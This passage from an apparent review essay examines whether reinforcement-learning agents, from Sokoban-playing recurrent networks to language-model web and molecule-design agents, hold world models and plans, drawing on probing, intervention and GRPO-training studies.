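Within Sokoban, the findings have held up in other DRC networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC four more times from different random starting points, and all four networks developed path channels and kernels that extend routes. Bush and colleagues found the same two concepts in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks and in one with nine layers and one tick. The nine-layer version runs like an ordinary recurrent network, with no extra computation between actions.

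They also examined a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. It appeared to improve its plans from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Probes for box movements got better until about layer 10, and those for the agent's movements until about layer 16, so the network may work out the pushes before the walking. Interventions on its first layer were very successful, although the researchers had to make the changes four times larger. They call these results preliminary. Repeated ticks therefore don't seem to be necessary for planning. However, every network in this group keeps the layout of the board, so none of them tests whether the method works without it.

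The one attempt at a different game was less conclusive. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Using probes, they found little sign of the agent approach direction. After some experimentation, they could decode a version restricted to the next 16 steps, but they weren't sure whether the network represented the direction of each move or only which squares the agent would visit. A shorter horizon makes sense in a game with moving ghosts, but adjusting a concept until a probe succeeds makes a chance success more likely. In this game, they also tested only what the network represents, not whether the agent uses it.

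### An agent that searches for food

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents closer to ordinary model-free ones. They used PPO to train the agents to forage in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. An agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, but it can see only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Food runs out in one place and slowly returns, so the agent needs to remember several places. Each episode takes place in a new world. The recurrent network has 512 units with no spatial layout, so nobody could guess in advance what each unit would represent.

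The agents first explored in widening loops from their starting point and later went directly back to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues didn't rely on this behaviour alone as evidence of planning. In a later article about the study, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) point out that an agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding at each step from memory, or using a simple rule.

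They therefore trained linear decoders to predict, from the network's activations, where the agent would later be relative to its current position. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the future or the past. The 2026 article describes the prediction of future positions as highly accurate and "a strong indicator of planning". The paper itself claims only that the decoders beat a baseline calculated from the agent's average movement.

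That baseline is weaker than a probe of the raw input, so the result could have a simpler explanation. The agent starts in the middle of the world and often returns there. If it is near the northern edge, it will probably be further south in 100 steps, even if it has no plan. A decoder that read only the agent's current position could therefore beat the average without detecting a plan. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the decoder with one given the agent's true position and recent movements.

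Unlike the Sokoban agents, the network was also trained with an extra loss that made it output its own position relative to the starting point. The agent is still model-free, like MR.Q. When the researchers removed this loss, the decoders no longer did better than chance, and the agents did worse in large worlds. Reward alone was apparently not enough to produce an encoding that a linear decoder could read.

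The study is good evidence that a general recurrent network can learn a state representation that tracks the agent's current and past locations, when training encourages it. The decoding tests don't reveal whether the network contains anything that predicts the results of the agent's actions, and they don't change the activations to see whether the agent would walk somewhere else. For designers, the most useful finding may be that one small extra loss made the network both more capable and easier to decode, without a model module.

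### The work involved

An inspector can query a world model written as program code, or one with a decoder like DreamerV3's, and read its prediction of where a box will end up after a push, for example.

To look for a plan inside DRC, researchers first had to guess how the agent might represent one. They then labelled thousands of episodes, trained probes and baselines, and designed 50 levels for the interventions. To get from the plan to the rule for moving a box, another team labelled 96 channels by hand. Many channels were shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the team had to correct for that before the maps made sense. This work covered only a small network playing a game with known rules, and the result is still incomplete.

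Some of this work gets easier with repetition. Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic procedure to find the path channels in their four additional networks. On the network they had already labelled by hand, it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. But the procedure looks for the kinds of channel they had already discovered, so it would help little with an agent that has an unfamiliar task or a different architecture.

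The extra work let the researchers trace a plan from the image of the board, through the kernels, to the channels that select the next action, so they know that the agent acts on it. Reading a module doesn't show this, and it remains unclear whether MuZero acts on what can be read from its module. The main advantage of a module is that an inspector can query it about any action, including ones the agent would never take. In DRC, competing channels suppress a rejected route within a few ticks, and after that an inspector can no longer read it.

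## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent reads and writes text. Its observation might be the text of a web page, and its action a line such as "click the search button", which a program then carries out. Its network is usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Reinforcement learning, usually model-free, then adjusts the network to earn more reward. Because pretraining is training in prediction, the network already contains a good deal of information about what actions lead to before reinforcement learning begins.

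A pretrained language model can serve as a world model or as a policy, depending on the text it has to continue. It can write the next page when given a web page and a click, or write the click when given a page and a task. In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same language model for the two jobs. The copy trained to predict pages listed the options in GitHub's "sort by" menu correctly, although its fine-tuning data contained no clicks on that menu, so it must have learned them in pretraining.

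While acting, however, a language-model agent predicts its own next word rather than the next page. Chu and colleagues class token-by-token generation as one-step prediction, and call a system a simulator only if it can roll out several steps under different actions. A language-model agent may have the knowledge needed for such a rollout but no component designated to produce one.

### Group relative policy optimisation

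A common algorithm for the second stage is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO without a critic. For a language model, the critic is typically another copy of the whole network, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. GRPO instead has the agent attempt the same task several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. Each attempt i gets an advantage:

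Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose an agent tries four times to buy a particular cable from an online shop. One attempt succeeds and gets a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all four attempts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the rewards.

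Training then changes the network's weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives it in this form:

min( ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" limits ρ as in PPO. With ε = 0.2, a token from the successful attempt can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the network, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

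The transition function is missing here for the same reason as in other policy gradient methods. The agent reads the shop's pages but doesn't write them, so their probabilities don't enter ρ, and the formula doesn't require the agent to predict a page correctly.

The label "model-free" fits these agents less well than it fits DQN. The training algorithm is model-free, but whether the agent uses a world model when it acts may depend on what it writes. An agent that writes "this link should open the list of cables" before clicking has predicted the next state and may have used the prediction to choose the link, but it might write no prediction on the next step.

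### Consulting a separate simulator

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, gave a web agent a simulator to consult before acting. Many actions on the web, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo, so an agent can't safely try every option and go back. Their system, WebDreamer, works as follows:

1. A language model suggests several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
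2. The simulator, also a language model, describes in a few words what each remaining action would change.
3. GPT-4o scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several such scores.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, reads the new page and starts again.

This is much like PlaNet's planning, with sentences in place of latent states. The table gives the share of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

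| Simulator | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |

Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after further training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. Without that training, the same network did not help on two of the three benchmarks, so the quality of the simulator matters. The second and third benchmarks had only about 100 tasks each, and GPT-4o's advantage was 11 tasks on the second and 5 on the third. A test in which GPT-4o scored the actions directly, without predicted results, is better evidence that the predictions help, because the agent then improved only slightly.

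The simulator makes the agent slower. On a classified ads site, a task took 184 seconds with WebDreamer and 68 without it. An agent that searched by visiting real pages and backtracking took 749 seconds. It completed slightly more tasks (26.2% on VisualWebArena), but it needs a test site that researchers can reset. Looking two or three steps ahead helped WebDreamer less than looking one step ahead, because the simulated plans began to include actions that the predicted pages didn't offer.

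In WebEvolver, the simulator also supplies training data. Fang and colleagues first trained an agent based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on its own successful attempts. Its success rate on 473 web tasks rose from 33.0% to 38.7% and then stopped improving. They then trained a second copy of the network to predict the next page and let the agent practise on the pages this copy generated, for up to seven steps at a time. This raised the rate to 42.5%, and adding a two-step look-ahead raised it to 51.4%. The method requires a second 70-billion-parameter network, and the look-ahead also requires GPT-4o to score the results.

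GPT-4o also judged the predicted pages, and its overall rating fell from 73% for the first predicted step to 52% for the second and 45% for the third. Fang and colleagues aren't worried about invented content, because the agent is supposed to learn flexible behaviour, and they think such content may even make the training data more varied. That's reasonable for training data, but anyone inspecting the predictions needs them to be accurate.

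Gu and colleagues prompted their agent, and Fang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on successful attempts only, so neither team used GRPO or a similar algorithm. A simulator can also provide experience for reinforcement learning, much as in Dyna. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such system, DreamGym, which generates transitions from a learned model.

A separate simulator is easy to inspect because it predicts the result of any action an inspector chooses, in words or readable pages. But the policy may have learned something different from what the simulator predicts.

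### Training the policy to predict

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to predict and act. Before each action, the network writes a forecast containing an outline of what will happen, keywords, an analysis and a percentage chance of success. It then reasons about the action and takes it. The percentage is a Q-value written as text, since it estimates how well the current plan will turn out.

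In their first attempts, the network learned the format for forecasts, but its forecasts were often wrong even though they looked plausible. They call this failure the "format-capability gap". They therefore changed an earlier stage, called mid-training, in which the network learns from 200 billion tokens of recorded agent behaviour. They had another language model insert summaries of what happened next into these recordings. They then fine-tuned the network on the format and trained it with reinforcement learning.

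The last stage rewards accurate forecasts as well as success. One part of the reward checks whether the forecast's keywords turn up later in the attempt. Another depends on the stated chance of success, q, and the outcome, I, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

calibration reward = I − (q − I)²

An agent that estimates its chance of success at 80% receives a reward of 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. If it estimates 10% and fails, the reward is −0.01.

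The table shows results for a model with 2 billion parameters after reinforcement learning. The search score is an average over seven question sets, and the maths score is the average percentage of competition problems solved.

| Mid-training data | Writes forecasts | Reward for accurate forecasts | Search | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary | Yes | No | 47.0 | 28.0 |
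| With summaries of the future | No | No | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| With summaries of the future | Yes | No | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| With summaries of the future | Yes | Yes | 50.6 | 29.5 |

The special mid-training helped only when the agent also wrote forecasts. The format-capability gap is less obvious in these scores than in the paper's account, because writing forecasts without the special mid-training did not lower scores on average. The gains are also modest for so much extra work. Zhang and colleagues chose a small model partly because mid-training a larger one would have cost too much.

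Training with the keyword reward doesn't necessarily give an agent a model of its environment. If an agent predicts that it will look up a composer's birthplace and then does so, the prediction comes true because the agent followed its own plan. A reader can use such a prediction, like the arrows decoded from DRC, to learn what the agent intends, but not what would happen if it did something else.

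Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, used forecasts that are easier to check. Their agent designs molecules. For each candidate, it writes down five predicted properties and an overall score, and a program then calculates the real values. The reward for each step combines the candidate's quality with the accuracy of the prediction:

step reward = (1 − α) · score + α · (1 − prediction error)

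The setting α determines how much accuracy counts. The best step determines the reward for the whole attempt, and GRPO does the rest. With 3,000 evaluations allowed, the average score of the best molecule was as follows:

| Version of the agent | Best score (± standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|
| With tools, no predictions | 4.071 ± 0.106 |
| Prompted to predict, no further training | 4.329 ± 0.092 |
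| Prompted to predict, with reinforcement learning | 4.385 ± 0.130 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for predictions, and the further improvement from reinforcement learning is smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit also depends on the network. In a simpler version without tools, predictions slightly lowered the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The full agent proposed valid molecules only 64% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the competing methods. After reinforcement learning, it called the evaluator more often in each conversation.

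An option that needs less computation is to train the network on prediction first and not use it to make forecasts later. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes this as a light warm-up that avoids the overhead of planning with a simulator. When Zhang and colleagues applied its data-generation method to their own tasks, they got 48.4 on search and 28.6 on maths after reinforcement learning. The gain on search was about half that of their full method. PaW, which *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* also covers, adds next-observation prediction as an extra training signal during reinforcement learning. Both approaches resemble MR.Q, in which prediction helps train the network but isn't used directly to choose actions.

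The option that takes the least work is to leave the world model implicit and not train the agent to forecast. The first row of Zhang and colleagues' table shows the results for such an agent, which went through the same three stages of training as the full method but with ordinary data and rewards. It scored 4.5 points lower than the full method on search and 1.5 points lower on maths, a loss many designers would accept to avoid preparing the summaries and the extra rewards. Anyone who wants to know what such an agent predicts has to look inside the network or rely on what it writes.

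### Values that don't decide the action

Researchers have found detailed knowledge inside language models and similar networks. For example, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board, and changing that representation changed its predicted moves. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether language-model agents also represent how good their possible actions are, and whether they use this information when choosing what to do.

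They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models. In the first task, Grid, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 map and can see only the four squares next to it. The prompt lists the squares it has already seen, but the agents often went back and forth between the same squares, and the smallest one reached the goal on only 13% of maps. The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop.

For Grid, Luo and colleagues defined an action's value by the length of the shortest route from the square it leads to, given what the agent has seen so far. For WebShop, they took pairs of products the agent might click on, let the model continue 40 times from each, and averaged the rewards. They then trained linear probes to pick the better action from activations recorded before the model wrote anything.

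The table gives the share of decisions in which only the probe or only the agent picked the better action.

| Task | Model | Only the probe was right | Only the agent was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

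Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. In Grid, the probe was right in at least 97% of decisions for every model, yet someone who used it to predict the agent's next move would often have been wrong. The WebShop figures probably overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers included only pages on which the model chose more than one product when sampled repeatedly, so the agent was likely to be undecided.

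The probe might also be doing some of the ranking of actions itself. Luo and colleagues compared it with simple rules, such as moving straight towards the goal and ignoring obstacles, and the probe did much better where the agent had to go around an obstacle. But they didn't compare it with a probe given the map directly, which might do quite well on a map of only 25 squares. The network certainly holds the information needed to rank the actions, but it may not have ranked them.

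To test whether the values affect behaviour, the researchers changed the activations. Moving them along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. The researchers then measured how the activations normally change when the values change, for instance when the prompt marks a square as blocked instead of free, and applied that change. In the later layers, this shifted the agent's preferences more reliably than random changes of the same size.

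Luo and colleagues used the probe to choose a direction and this second method to push the agent towards it. Success in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model and from 59% to 68% for the largest, and rewards in WebShop rose too. Some of the improvement in Grid may have a simpler cause, because the system also replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move the probe rated highest. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that marking a square as blocked changes other things in the network besides the values of actions.

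The study is strong evidence against assuming that an agent uses whatever information a probe can decode. The Sokoban agent did use the decoded information, but only the interventions could establish this. It is also risky to conclude that an agent doesn't use the information because steering along the probe's direction fails. The agent may use the same information in another form, or other influences, such as a tendency to repeat earlier actions, may outweigh it. "Represented but not decisive" would describe the findings better than the paper's title.

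None of the agents had been trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. GRPO directly raises the probability of actions that lead to reward, so it might train an agent to act on values it already represents. Repeating the experiment before and after such training would test this. The probe would still measure a value, not a prediction of the next state.

### Whether written reasoning can replace a model

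Written reasoning seems to avoid these difficulties. A written forecast is more inspectable than any latent state in that the agent states in plain words what it expects from an action, and anyone can compare the statement with what happens. People can also ask a language model about actions it hasn't considered, which they can't do with DRC.

WebDreamer's forecasts affect its actions because the system picks the action whose predicted result scores highest. A single network that writes a forecast and then an action can forecast accurately but choose the action on other grounds, just as the networks in Luo and colleagues' study held information about the better move but made a worse one.

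Li and colleagues' prompt instructs their agent to write the molecule first, then the predicted properties, and then to call the evaluator immediately. The written prediction therefore can't influence the choice of that molecule. It can affect only later candidates, for instance when the agent sees how far off the prediction was.

Ordinary GRPO does little to keep written forecasts accurate. In the cable example, suppose the agent wrote during its successful attempt that a link would open the returns page, but the link opened a list of cables and the agent bought the right one. The false sentence gets the same advantage, 1.73, as the click that followed it, while a correct forecast in a failed attempt gets −0.58. Over many attempts, GRPO will favour accurate forecasts if they lead to better actions, but not if the actions don't depend on the forecasts.

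Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues reward accurate forecasts directly, which should make the forecasts more reliable but doesn't make the agent base its actions on them. Researchers could test whether the agent uses a forecast by replacing it with a false one before the agent acts and seeing whether it chooses differently. This is the same kind of intervention as changing activations, but it is much easier because they can read what they are changing.

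Asking the agent a separate question has a similar weakness. If someone asks what would happen after a click, the network responds to a different prompt than the one it uses to choose actions. The answer is evidence of what information the network contains, but not of which information affected its choice.

Luo and colleagues' results don't show how serious the problem is for agents that reason at length, because their Qwen models had no special reasoning mode and they ran GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort. Writing out the consequences of each move might let an agent act on values it already represents. If so, its text would be a better guide to its decisions.
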